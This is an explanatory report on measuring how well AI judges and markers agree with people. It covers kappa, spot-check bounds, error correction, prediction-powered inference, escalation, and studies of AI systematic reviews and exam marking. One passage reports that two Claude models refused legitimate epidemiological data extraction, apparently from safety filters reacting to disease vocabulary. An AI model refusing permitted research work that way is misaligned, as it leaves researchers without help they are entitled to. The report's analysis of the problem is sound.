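In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026), a program read records of AI agents at work and reported whether an agent had re-checked a calculator's result. One of the researchers reviewed 81 of these reports and found a genuine re-check in only 6 cases. The program classified 4 of those 6 and 63 of the other 75 correctly, so it agreed with the reviewer 82.7% of the time. The agreement expected by chance was 75.8%, which gives a kappa of (82.7 − 75.8) / (100 − 75.8), or 0.29. A program that always reported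 "no re-check" would have had higher raw agreement, 92.6%, but a kappa of zero.

Kappa has problems when one label is much more common than the other, and some researchers report other coefficients. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), for example, gives PABAK and Gwet's AC1. On the 81 reports, PABAK is 0.65 and AC1 is 0.77, because they define chance agreement differently. An authority that saw only one of the three coefficients could judge the same program quite differently depending on which one it was, so it should ask for the counts themselves, here 4 out of 6 and 63 out of 75.

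High agreement with the truth does not guarantee a correct pass rate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can still put a model's score up to 15 percentage points too high or too low. If the judge overrates one model and underrates another, it could rank them wrongly even when their true scores are almost 30 points apart.

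Consistency is even weaker evidence. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge that always prefers whichever of two answers comes first would get a perfect score for agreeing with itself.

### Spot checks

An exam board has an AI mark 100,000 scripts. Examiners then re-mark 300 of them, chosen at random, and find no serious errors. If the AI's true rate of serious errors were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The board can therefore take 1% as a 95% upper bound on the error rate, since a higher rate would produce at least one error in more than 95% of such samples. That bound still allows for up to about 1,000 serious errors in the 100,000 scripts.

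If the checks find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks. The board would need about 3,000 clean checks to bound the rate at 0.1%, which is about 100 scripts in its batch. The size of the batch hardly matters, so 300 clean checks give a bound of about 1% for 10,000 scripts or for a million.

These figures assume that an examiner who re-marks a script with a serious error always notices it. If examiners notice only 60% of such errors, a clean sample of 300 puts an upper bound of 1% on the errors they would notice, and therefore about 1.7% (1% / 0.6) on all serious errors. The board would need 500 clean checks to bring the bound for all serious errors back to 1%. Experiments with planted errors can measure the percentage that reviewers notice.

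| Random checks | Serious errors found | Upper bound if reviewers notice every error | Upper bound if they notice 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | 0.43% |

A bound on the error rate for the whole batch may be a poor guide to the error rate in a small group within it. If 2% of candidates write in an unusual style, a random sample of 300 will contain about 6 of their scripts. If checkers find no errors in those 6, the upper bound for that group is still 39%. To get a bound of 1%, the board would have to check 300 of the group's scripts and find no errors.

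Checking a random sample also works poorly when the AI is meant to find something rare. Suppose that 1 drug application in 1,000 contains invented data and that the AI misses all of it. A random sample of 300 applications would include none of these 74% of the time, and the AI would appear faultless. To learn how often the AI misses invented data, the agency has to collect or construct applications that contain it.

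### Correcting a known error rate

An authority that knows an AI's sensitivity and specificity can correct the pass rate it reports. The AI passes some scripts rightly and others wrongly, so its pass rate is

observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

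If the AI passes 80% of scripts, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the true pass rate is 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%.

| | Deserve a pass | Deserve a fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes | 731 | 69 | 800 |
| AI fails | 38 | 162 | 200 |
| Total | 769 | 231 | 1,000 |

The reported pass rate is only 3 points too high, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. But about 9% of the passes and 19% of the fails are wrong. The formula corrects the total without showing which 107 candidates have the wrong result.

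An uncorrected pass rate can also distort comparisons. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Such a judge overstates the true pass rate when that rate is below 75% and understates it when the rate is higher. A real improvement of 10 points would appear as only 6.

In practice, the authority has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from cases that people have checked, which adds uncertainty. If the board in the example used 100 scripts that deserved a pass and 100 that deserved a fail, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 6 points either side of 77%, however many scripts the AI marked. Examiners would get an interval of about the same width by marking 200 random scripts without the AI, so the correction would save no human work here.

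Lee and colleagues work out when using an AI judge, and correcting for its errors, gives a more precise estimate than human checking alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, and it can judge an unlimited number of cases, both must be above about 85% for this ever to happen. At 90%, the AI helps only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If nearly every script deserves a pass, the board would do better to have people mark the sample without the AI.

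The correction has worked on real data. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini judge pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on, and used a tenth of the votes to estimate the model's error rates. Across six chatbots, the correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which would be too imprecise to separate two similar chatbots.

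Jain and colleagues corrected for their judges' errors by estimating the error rates of all 14 judges together. For the six models whose feedback people had checked, the worst single judge had misestimated the percentage of valid feedback by 17.6 points. After the correction, which used human labels for five of those models, the largest error was 1.2 points. The correction depends on each judge having the same error rates whichever model wrote the feedback, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption.

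Where error rates differ between kinds of case, such as short and long essays, the authority can estimate them separately. Each group then needs its own human-checked cases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes such a method.

### Combining many AI marks with few human ones

Another method suits numerical marks as well as passes and fails. The AI marks every script, examiners also mark a random sample, and the board uses the average difference between the two to correct the AI's average. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. As Dorner and colleagues set it out, with *N* scripts that only the AI marks and *n* that both mark, the estimate is

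average AI mark on the *N* scripts + average of (human mark − AI mark) on the *n* scripts

and its variance, the square of its standard error, is

Var(AI mark) / *N* + Var(human mark − AI mark) / *n*

The first term is tiny when the AI marks a very large number of scripts. The second is small when the AI's marks are close to the examiners' or differ from them by a constant amount.

Suppose that human marks have a standard deviation of 10 and the differences between human and AI marks have a standard deviation of 4. With 400 scripts marked by both, the second term is 16 / 400, or 0.04. Human marking alone has a variance of 100 / *n*, so the board would need 2,500 human marks to get the same precision without the AI. If the AI's average is 62.0 and the examiners' marks are 1.5 lower on average, the board can report an average of 60.5, give or take about 0.4.

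The method estimates the average precisely but doesn't make any one candidate's mark more reliable. If the differences follow a normal distribution, then even after the board has subtracted 1.5 from every AI mark, about a third of candidates would have a mark more than 4 away from what the examiner would give, and about 1 in 20 would be more than 8 away. Another 10,000 human marks would make the average more precise but wouldn't reduce these differences. The method is useful to a ministry that wants to know whether standards have risen, or a laboratory that wants to know how often its model gives harmful answers, but it doesn't help a candidate who is two marks below a grade boundary.

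A poor AI could make the estimate less precise than human marking alone, as would happen here if the differences had a standard deviation of 12. A refined version of the method avoids this by giving the AI less weight when its marks follow the examiners' less closely. With unlimited AI marks, each human mark then adds as much precision as 1 / (1 − *r*²) human marks would without AI, where *r* is the correlation between human and AI marks. A sixfold gain like the one above requires a correlation of about 0.92.

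Prediction-powered inference is often more precise than Rogan and Gladen's formula. With the pass-fail figures used earlier, its refined version would make 200 randomly chosen human-checked scripts as informative as about 375. But it is less reliable if the mix of cases changes. Suppose that in June, when 77% of candidates deserve to pass, the board finds that the AI's pass rate is 3 points too high. In November, only 40% deserve to pass. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the AI would now pass 56%, and subtracting the old 3 points would give 53%. Rogan and Gladen's formula would still give 40%. Lee and colleagues confirm the pattern in simulations, which assume that the AI passes good and bad scripts at the same rates as before. A new exam paper could easily change those rates.

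### When the judge is no better than the model it judges

AI laboratories would like to use existing models to judge new ones, which may well be better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many judgements it makes.

The proof covers evaluations that score each output as right or wrong. The human-labelled cases must be a random sample, and the method must give an unbiased estimate without using a detailed model of which questions are hard. The judge must agree with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. Dorner and colleagues are considering tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, because the judge's agreement rate and the model's score are then comparable measures of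 ability.

The judge's mistakes limit how much it can add to human labels. Suppose a new model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. At best, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and wrongly flags 100 correct ones, and only people can tell which are which. Combining 400 human labels with the judge's verdicts then gives an estimate about as precise as 720 human labels would give alone. If the judge instead catches 50 wrong answers and raises 50 false alarms, the same 400 labels are equivalent to only about 500.

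Dorner and colleagues measured the possible gain on a multiple-choice test and on a set of chatbot comparisons. With right-or-wrong judgements, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. In the earlier studies they cite, the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

The proof depends only on the two percentages, so it also applies to some evaluations of human work or of older models. A judge with the rates from *Beyond Consensus* correctly identifies 96% of valid feedback and 25% of invalid feedback. It agrees with people 91% of the time, which is less than the 92.5% of feedback that is valid. By the correlation formula, 400 human labels plus unlimited judgements from this judge would give about the same precision as 425 human labels alone.

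A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could get round this limit and reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four. Such a judge is most likely to be available where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where developers have enough data to train a specialist judge. A laboratory testing its most capable model on questions that are as hard to check as to answer should probably assume that an AI judge will save less than half of the human labels.

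### Sending doubtful cases to people

The methods so far produce a total or an average. An authority that has to issue individual findings might accept only those the AI is confident in and give the rest to people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set the confidence threshold so that the accepted findings agree with human judgement at a rate the authority chooses.

The authority first chooses a target, such as 85% agreement between the AI and people, and a tolerable risk of missing it, such as 10%. People label a few hundred cases, and the AI judges the same cases and gives a confidence score for each. The authority sets a confidence threshold that includes only the AI's most confident judgements, then lowers it step by step. At each step it calculates an upper bound on the rate of disagreement among the included judgements, as for spot checks, and it stops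 before the bound exceeds 15%.

A model's stated confidence and the probability it assigned to its answer were both poor guides to whether people would agree with it. Jung and colleagues instead showed the model examples of several people's preferences, had it imitate each person in turn, and used the agreement among the imitations as the confidence score. For GPT-4, this halved the average gap between confidence and actual agreement with people.

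The researchers tested the procedure on comparisons of chatbot answers, using 500 human-labelled cases to set the thresholds. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of all comparisons. The procedure met its target of 85% agreement in 91% of 1,000 runs, close to the guaranteed 90%, and kept 63% of the comparisons. When the researchers instead treated GPT-4's probabilities as accurate, they met the target in 0.1% of runs. These models are old, but a newer model's confidence would need the same testing.

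In this experiment, a cheap model passed doubtful cases to more expensive ones, and a case stayed undecided if no model was confident enough. An authority would give the undecided cases to people. Out of 100,000 cases, people would judge about 37,000. Up to 15% of the other 63,000, about 9,500 findings, might differ from what people would have decided, and few exam boards would accept that. To show with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most 1%, a board would need people to check about 300 cases above the confidence threshold and find no disagreements.

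The guarantee has conditions:

- The human-labelled cases must be a random sample of the kind of case the AI will judge.
- The risk of disagreement has to rise, at least roughly, as confidence falls. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* warns that this may not hold in practice and proposes training a separate estimator of confidence.
- The promised rate is an average over all the kept cases, so it could be much lower for a small group of candidates.
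- It measures agreement with the majority of human labellers, who may be wrong.

Jung and colleagues tested the first condition by setting the thresholds on answers from some chatbots and then judging answers from others. The procedure still met its targets more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging, but all the answers came from the same collection of chatbot conversations, and a new exam paper might be a bigger change than a change of chatbots.

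The cases that the AI refers to human reviewers are also harder for people. Human labellers agreed with the majority 82% of the time on the cases the procedure left undecided, compared with 90% on those it decided. An authority should therefore expect its reviewers to disagree more on these cases than on ordinary ones. It should also spot-check the confident findings, because reviewers would otherwise never see the AI's confident mistakes.

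### What a sample cannot cover

Every calculation above treats the human labels as correct, so a larger sample will not reveal a bias that examiners and the AI share, such as a preference for long essays. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that an AI judge's comparisons also cannot, by themselves, separate the quality of an answer from the judge's preferences about presentation. If the authority has a few labels it can trust, it can use them to test for the bias.

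Human checking sometimes doesn't support more confidence in a result. Adeniji and colleagues asked two people to label 40 records of agents at work without seeing the program's reports or each other's labels. On whether the agent had checked a result, the two people agreed with each other (kappa 0.29) no better than the program had agreed with the first reviewer. The program's low agreement score is therefore hard to interpret, because the question may be too vague for anyone to answer consistently.

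In other cases, a model produces part of the "human" standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports agreement figures for an AI judge of code quality on 54 sets of code. Experts had scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts had labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges this as a real weakness. An authority reading such a figure should check who or what produced the labels before considering how many there were.

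A sample also covers only the batch it came from, so 300 clean checks on this summer's chemistry scripts give no bound for next summer's. If a board runs 20 exams and wants a 1% bound for each, it needs 6,000 clean checks every session. It could pool the exams and check 300 scripts in all, but then one exam with 5,000 of the 100,000 scripts could have an error rate of almost 20% while the overall rate stayed below 1%.

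Candidates can also change how they answer because an AI is marking them. Suppose 10 candidates out of 100,000 have discovered a phrase that reliably raises the AI's mark. A random check of 300 scripts has a 3% chance of including at least one of them. By the next session the phrase may have spread on social media and appear in 5,000 scripts, and the board would have had no warning from the first session's clean sample. The board would have a better chance of finding the phrase first if it paid people to try to fool the AI before the exam.

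## Studies that compare AI assessors with human assessors

In a spot check, the person who re-marks the sample is assumed to be right. Studies can do better by giving the same cases to an AI and to people and comparing both sets of answers with a third. Someone has to produce that third set, though, and many studies only compare the AI with one group of people. The most ambitious work concerns systematic reviews, which combine the results of all the research on a question, such as whether a treatment works.

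### otto-SR

To produce a systematic review, researchers search databases, which may return tens of thousands of citations, and screen them for studies that meet the review's criteria. They extract data from each eligible study, such as the number of patients and the size of the effect, and judge how likely its methods are to have biased the result. They often pool the data statistically in a meta-analysis.

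otto-SR is a system of AI agents that covers this process from search to analysis. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues tested it in four phases. On the project page, Cao (2025) names GPT-4.1 as the model for screening and o3-mini-high as the model for extraction. Graduate-level researchers did the same work in the first two phases.

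| Phase | Material | Standard | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 citations from 5 reviews | The original reviewers' final decisions | Sensitivity 96.7%, specificity 97.9% | Sensitivity 81.7%, specificity 98.1% |
| Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies | Answers settled by blinded adjudication | 93.1% accurate | 79.7% accurate |
| Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | Ratings settled by blinded adjudication | Agreement of 0.74 to 0.98 | No comparison |
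| Redoing published reviews | 146,276 citations for 12 reviews | The published reviews, with two people checking discrepancies | 114 eligible studies | 64 eligible studies |

In screening, otto-SR was more sensitive than the researchers. Out of 100 eligible studies, it would miss about 3 and the researchers would miss about 18. Its specificity was slightly lower than theirs, although the project page claims it was higher.

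The standard for screening was what the original reviewers decided after reading the full texts. If they overlooked an eligible study, including it counted as an error. The standard for extraction was stronger because adjudicators checked the original reviewers' answers blind, so a reviewer's mistake was not automatically treated as correct.

The result for bias is harder to interpret. The researchers measured agreement on three standard checklists with Gwet's AC2, which is related to AC1 and can be high simply because most cases get the same rating. The coefficient was 0.98 on the checklist for randomised trials (RoB 2), 0.95 on the one for observational studies and 0.74 on the one for diagnostic tests. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* compared ChatGPT-4o's RoB 2 ratings with those of Cochrane authors and found only fair to moderate agreement. The model recognised 53% of the studies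 at high risk of bias, with a specificity of 99%. If one study in ten were at high risk, an assessor with those rates would agree with the Cochrane authors 94% of the time but miss nearly half of the high-risk studies.

In the last phase, the team used otto-SR to redo and update the main analysis of all twelve reviews in one issue from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews evidence on health care. This took two days, and Cao estimates that it would take people about 12 work-years. otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, although some of the 50 extra studies (54 according to the project page) may have been published after the original searches. In the new meta-analyses, two reviews gained a statistically significant effect and a third lost one.

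Those three changes came from otto-SR's output after two people had verified it. They are therefore evidence for using an AI as the primary assessor with human checks, and weaker evidence about using an AI as the sole assessor. The checking could take substantial work. If specificity was 97.9% here too, otto-SR would have let through about 3,070 ineligible citations along with the 114 eligible studies.

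The study is a preprint released in June 2025 without journal review, and nobody outside the team seems to have repeated it. Repeating it would be difficult because the tool was still unreleased in 2026, according to *Otto-SR*, a UBC Wiki page by a health librarian. Cochrane is planning its own comparison of human, semi-automated and fully automated methods within ongoing reviews. In slides published by the National Academies, Cochrane ranked two other tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, highest among the candidates it had assessed.

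### Why results vary so much

Published results for data extraction alone range from excellent to poor. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports 92.4% agreement with human reviewers and an error rate of 5.2%. Another team developed an open-source system using a large review of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, then tested it with OpenAI's o3 model on five trials from a later search, where its accuracy was 75.3%. The system returned a value for 93.5% of the required variables but the correct value for only 74.9%, and the developers considered it inadequate for extracting numerical data.

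The same team also tested its GPT-4o version on ten trials of psoriasis drugs. Accuracy was 84.4% at first and 96.3% after the developers changed the method to extract a few variables at a time. Since they made the change to fix oversights on those same trials, 96.3% probably overstates the system's accuracy. Results differed by roughly 10 to 20 points depending on the review and the method, comparable to the gap of about 13 points between otto-SR and the humans it was compared with.

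Epidemiology shows what makes extraction difficult. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) introduces AgentSLR, which tests models on reviews of dangerous pathogens such as Ebola and Lassa. A paper may give several estimates of a disease's fatality rate, for different ages, places and dates, and some may come from earlier papers that it cites. The model has to record each estimate with the right context. AgentSLR scores this with F1, which combines precision (the percentage of the AI's answers that are right) and recall (another name for sensitivity):

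F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Across five models, the average F1 was 0.72 to 0.80 for detecting that a paper contained a given type of data, but only 0.61 to 0.67 for filling in the details. For disease parameters, such as fatality rates, no model reached 0.60 on the details. Six epidemiologists checked the output of one model, gpt-oss-120b. They judged 77% to 83% of the completed fields accurate, but said that 60% of the mathematical models of transmission it had extracted were irrelevant. They said that most of the false positives were easy to spot.

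The researchers also tried to include Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but both models refused the work, which they attribute to safety filters reacting to epidemiological vocabulary. A health agency could not have predicted these refusals from an accuracy figure measured in another field.

In screening, precision depends heavily on the proportion of citations that are eligible. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six models on 23 Cochrane reviews. On a balanced set of 800 citations, the best precision was 93%. On the full search results, nearly 120,000 citations with very few eligible studies, the precision of the best models and prompts fell to between 0.4% and 9.6%, although sensitivity stayed at 76% to 100%. At a precision of 0.4%, a reviewer has to check an average of 250 citations selected by the model to find one eligible study.

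The standard an AI assessor is compared with can change the result as much as the choice of model. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tested GPT-4o on a continually updated review of drug treatments for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. GPT-4o found 100% of the studies that reviewers eventually included, but its sensitivity varied from 58% to 100% when measured against the citations that people kept after reading only titles and abstracts. People later rejected many of those citations, so GPT-4o's disagreement with them during the title and abstract screening did no harm.

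Whether an AI outperforms human reviewers also depends on which reviewers it is compared with. The researchers compared with otto-SR had a sensitivity of 81.7%, and the best human result in the study of 23 Cochrane reviews was 77.5%. Elicit, which sells a rival tool, reports 98% for pairs of human reviewers and 97% for its own tool on abstracts. At 97%, the tool would score well above the first two groups and slightly below the third.

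AgentSLR's results suggest that human work adds most when screening abstracts. A model that screened abstracts and then full texts kept 81% of the relevant articles, compared with 92% when people screened the abstracts first. Part of that gain comes from how the comparison was set up, because the epidemiologists' final list could include only articles that had passed the same human screening. But the model also kept more relevant articles, 89%, when it skipped the abstracts and read every full text, so it had been losing some by judging them from too little text. Reviewers probably won't ever see a relevant article that the model has discarded, whereas they can remove an irrelevant one later.

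### Checking whether a review reports its methods

Journals ask reviewers and editors to check that a systematic review reports everything it should. The usual checklist, PRISMA 2020, includes items such as the search strategy and sources of funding. Checking for complete reporting is a small part of peer review, since a paper can report its methods completely and still be wrong, but the checklist lets researchers compare AI with human experts item by item.

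*Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (Kataoka, So and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately ten models check whether systematic reviews follow the PRISMA 2020 reporting guideline. Giving the models the PRISMA checklist raised their average accuracy from 45% to about 79%. Qwen3-Max then checked 120 reviews of rehabilitation research, with a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 49.3%.

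A positive here means that the review reports the item. The model therefore recognised nearly all the reported items, but it also marked about half of the missing items as reported. For 14 items, it missed every omission. For example, 92 of the reviews did not describe how they tabulated or displayed results, and the model marked all 92 as having done so.

The accuracy of 78.2% implies that about 63% of the items were present. Out of 1,000 items, 369 would be missing. The model would report 213 items as missing, and 182 of those reports would be correct, so an editor could take them fairly seriously. The model would fail to report the other 187 missing items, so a result showing nothing missing would be poor evidence that a review was complete.

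Some models erred towards false alarms. On ten reviews, GPT-5 caught 85.7% of omissions (its specificity) but recognised only 77.2% of the items that were reported (its sensitivity), so it wrongly flagged many items as missing. GPT-4o recognised 97.3% of reported items but caught only 33.9% of omissions. Kataoka and colleagues suggest using models with high sensitivity for a first check. An editor who mainly wants to find omissions would do better with a high-specificity model, accepting some false alarms that a person can quickly dismiss.

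### Marking exam scripts

Studies of marking compare the marks given by an AI with those given by one or more people. They often measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa in which a disagreement of ten marks counts 100 times as much as a disagreement of one.

*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result. In every subject, the best model agreed with human examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. Two examiners independently marked 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the national exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. About 15% of the answers included handwriting. The models received the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik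 and colleagues, 2026) found much lower agreement on 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had marked as part of students' degrees.

| Work | Study | Best AI–human agreement | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCSE English | Fox and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| GCSE maths | Fox and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| GCSE sciences | Fox and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.69 |
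| Psychology, Cambridge | Corsi and colleagues | 0.62 | Not measured |
| Psychology, Nottingham | Corsi and colleagues | 0.42 | Not measured |
| Psychology, Manchester Metropolitan | Corsi and colleagues | 0.35 | Not measured |

A model can agree with two examiners better than they agree with each other, as will any marker with less random error than theirs. Suppose that each examiner gives the mark that a large panel of examiners would settle on, plus a random error. If one treats the kappas for English as ordinary correlations, each examiner's marks correlate with the panel's at √0.65, or 0.81. The model's correlation with the panel is then 0.75 / 0.81, or 0.93. Under these assumptions the model predicts the panel's marks better than either examiner does, though the panel might still be wrong.

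There are reasons to be careful with these results. Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, which sells AI tutoring and marking, and the study used the company's own mock exams. The English result rests on eight questions and 899 answers. The researchers also picked the best model for each subject on the same answers they used to report its score, which favours models that scored well by chance, although most models came close to the examiners. Finally, they sampled answers from the full range of attainment, which tends to raise agreement coefficients because markers find it easier to tell a very good answer from a very bad one than to separate two average ones.

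Corsi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose each model's instructions and reported results on the rest. All three models marked too close to the middle. On average, they marked assignments that staff had put below 50 nearly 12 points higher than staff had, and those that had earned a First (the top class of degree, 70 or above) nearly 12 points lower. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the AI marks differed by about 3. Any imperfect assessor would show some of this pattern, because the highest human marks include a few that were too generous. But every model's marks were also less spread out than the human marks at every university.

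Using several models did not help much. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. The models' marks were closest to one another at Manchester Metropolitan, where they differed most from the staff's marks.

Correcting Claude's marks afterwards only partly helped. Adding 3.9 points to each mark reduced the average error from 7.4 points to 6.7 and raised kappa from 0.39 to 0.46. Stretching the marks to match the spread of the human ones raised kappa further, to 0.49, but increased the average error to 7.6 because it also magnified the model's individual mistakes. A university that chose between the two corrections by kappa alone would pick the one with the larger average error.

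Detailed instructions did not solve the problem either. None of the models improved when given the university's full marking criteria or an explicit warning against bunching marks in the middle, and the full criteria increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points. The best instructions differed between models, and those that worked best at one university did not reliably work best at another.

Each model marked 165 assignments five times, and the marks barely changed between runs. The degree class stayed the same for 99.4% of assignments with the most stable model and 86.7% with the least stable, so running the least stable model again could change the class for about one student in eight. The models mostly made the same errors each time, though.

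### Differences between groups of candidates

Even when an AI's average error is small, it may be too harsh on one group and too lenient on another. Fox and colleagues did not compare groups of candidates, and Corsi and colleagues compared universities. Williamson describes a 2024 study in which Johnson and Zhang had GPT-4o mark essays without giving it examples and also predict each writer's race or ethnicity. The marks differed between the predicted groups, and the model predicted ethnicity better than it predicted the score. Johnson and Zhang concluded that the essay features that revealed ethnicity were also associated with the unfairness, but they could not identify those features.

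The researchers compared the gap between AI and human marks in each group, then repeated the comparison among candidates of similar ability, as estimated from human marks. The second step matters if a model bunches marks in the middle. Suppose that human assessors give one school's pupils an average of 75 and another's 50, while the AI gives averages of 70 and 53. The first school has good reason to complain, but the AI could have marked its pupils down only because their essays were good. If the gap still differs between groups when pupils are of similar ability, the model may be reacting to something else, such as dialect.

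In Corsi and colleagues' study, the models' average error was about 3 points larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge. Differences in how many students got high or low marks explained only about an eighth of this gap. Even on assignments in the same degree class, the models were less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan, for reasons the study could not separate. If Manchester Metropolitan had relied on Cambridge's figures, it would have expected much more accurate marking than the models gave.

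### What agreement with human marks can prove

Williamson's January 2026 working paper explains why an exam board needs evidence of validity even when an AI's marks agree closely with an examiner's. Marks are valid if they measure the knowledge and skill the exam is about, and an AI might match an examiner's marks by responding to something else. For example, if good candidates usually write long sentences, an AI that rewards long sentences will agree fairly well with examiners until candidates find out and start writing longer sentences.

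A kappa of 0.7 between two examiners can carry a quite different risk from a kappa of 0.7 between an AI and an examiner. Two examiners often differ because of individual quirks, which partly cancel out across a large exam. An AI's marks may differ from an examiner's both because of the examiner's quirks and because of a systematic difference in how the AI marks, which affects every candidate it marks.

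What evidence a board needs depends on what it claims about the AI. Williamson takes four possible claims from the testing literature.

1. *Prediction.* The AI gives the mark that a person would have given, by whatever method. Agreement on the relevant exam and candidates supports this claim, and if a board has only agreement figures, it can't claim anything stronger.
2. *Complement.* The AI measures some aspects of the work better than people and others worse. For example, it might apply rules of grammar more consistently while an examiner judges the argument. The board would need evidence about each aspect, and about the combined mark.
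3. *Replication.* The AI does what examiners do, including what they do badly. The board would have to show that the AI responds to the same qualities in a script. Few boards would want this, since it would preserve examiners' inconsistencies.
4. *Improvement.* The AI keeps the strengths of human marking and lacks its faults. Agreement with ordinary marks cannot establish this, because a better marker would sometimes disagree with them. The board would need a better standard, such as marks agreed by a panel of senior examiners, or evidence from outside the exam.

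Cao and colleagues claim that otto-SR improves on human reviewers, and the blinded adjudication in their second phase is the right sort of evidence for that. Their first phase measured agreement with the original reviewers' screening decisions, which supports a different claim, that otto-SR predicts those decisions. Fox and colleagues present their models as reliable second markers, which is also closer to a claim of prediction.

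Some evidence suggests that AI and human markers respond to different features of students' work. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as its length, range of vocabulary and readability. The human marks correlated reliably with 5 of them and the combined AI marks with 20. Part of this difference is expected because averaging three models' marks reduces random error and makes weak correlations easier to detect. The pattern was clear at Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan but absent at Nottingham. These results justify further investigation but do not prove that the models marked style instead of psychology.

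*LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) reports a concordance of 0.81 between GPT-5's marks for school work and those of one human marker. (Concordance is like correlation but also falls if one marker is consistently harsher.) Simply asking the model for a mark gave closer agreement than a procedure that broke marking into separate steps tied to the curriculum. But marks produced this way may be harder to justify, so a board that had to show how a mark followed from the criteria might still prefer the step-by-step procedure.

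Altering a script can show what an AI marker is responding to. When researchers shuffled the words of an answer or repeated a paragraph several times, some systems based on neural networks gave the altered scripts more marks than they deserved. An exam board could also replace the second half of an essay with nonsense to see whether the mark falls. Williamson notes that without additional evidence, nobody could tell whether an AI had based its mark on the first half alone. Ofqual requires markers to consider all the admissible evidence, but an AI that ignored half of it could still agree with examiners most of the time, because candidates who begin an essay well usually finish it well.

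### When the human answers are in doubt

Ranking AI assessors by how often they agree with a human assessor can put a less accurate AI above a more accurate one. Suppose an examiner passes or fails 1,000 scripts and gets 900 right, and three AIs then mark the same scripts. The first AI makes no mistakes, so it agrees with the examiner on 900. The second also gets 900 right, but its mistakes are independent of hers, so it agrees with her on about 820. The third has learned to make exactly the same mistakes as the examiner. It agrees with her on all 1,000 and ranks first, although it is no more accurate than the second and less accurate than the first.

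Asking other people to settle the disagreements would show that the first AI was right. It would not reveal the third AI's mistakes, because that AI never disagrees with the examiner. The checks in otto-SR's last phase have the same limit. Two people reviewed every discrepancy between otto-SR and the original authors, so they would have missed any mistake that otto-SR and the original authors shared.

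Unreliable human judgments can also make an AI look worse than it is. Corsi and colleagues had only one mark for each assignment, so they could not measure how well the staff at each university agreed. For comparison, they used published studies in which correlations between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best AI–human correlation was 0.68 at Cambridge, within that range, and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan, below it. The AI may have marked the Manchester Metropolitan assignments badly, the staff there may have marked less consistently, or both. Corsi and colleagues list the human marks among the possible causes.

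More human markers would help separate these explanations. Fox and colleagues used two examiners per answer and showed that their models' marks were about as close to the examiners' as another examiner's would be, but they acknowledge that two people cannot represent examiners in general. They could have used a panel of ten to estimate the panel's mark directly and see whether the models came closer to it than a typical examiner did.

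If all the examiners share a bias with the AI, only evidence from outside the comparison can reveal it. A university could check whether AI marks or staff marks better predict students' marks in later years, although the people who give those later marks may have the same bias. Better evidence is sometimes available in medicine. For the three Cochrane reviews whose conclusions changed, a large new trial could show whether the treatments work, which agreement between otto-SR and the people who checked it cannot show.

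## Tests of AI auditors on models with known faults

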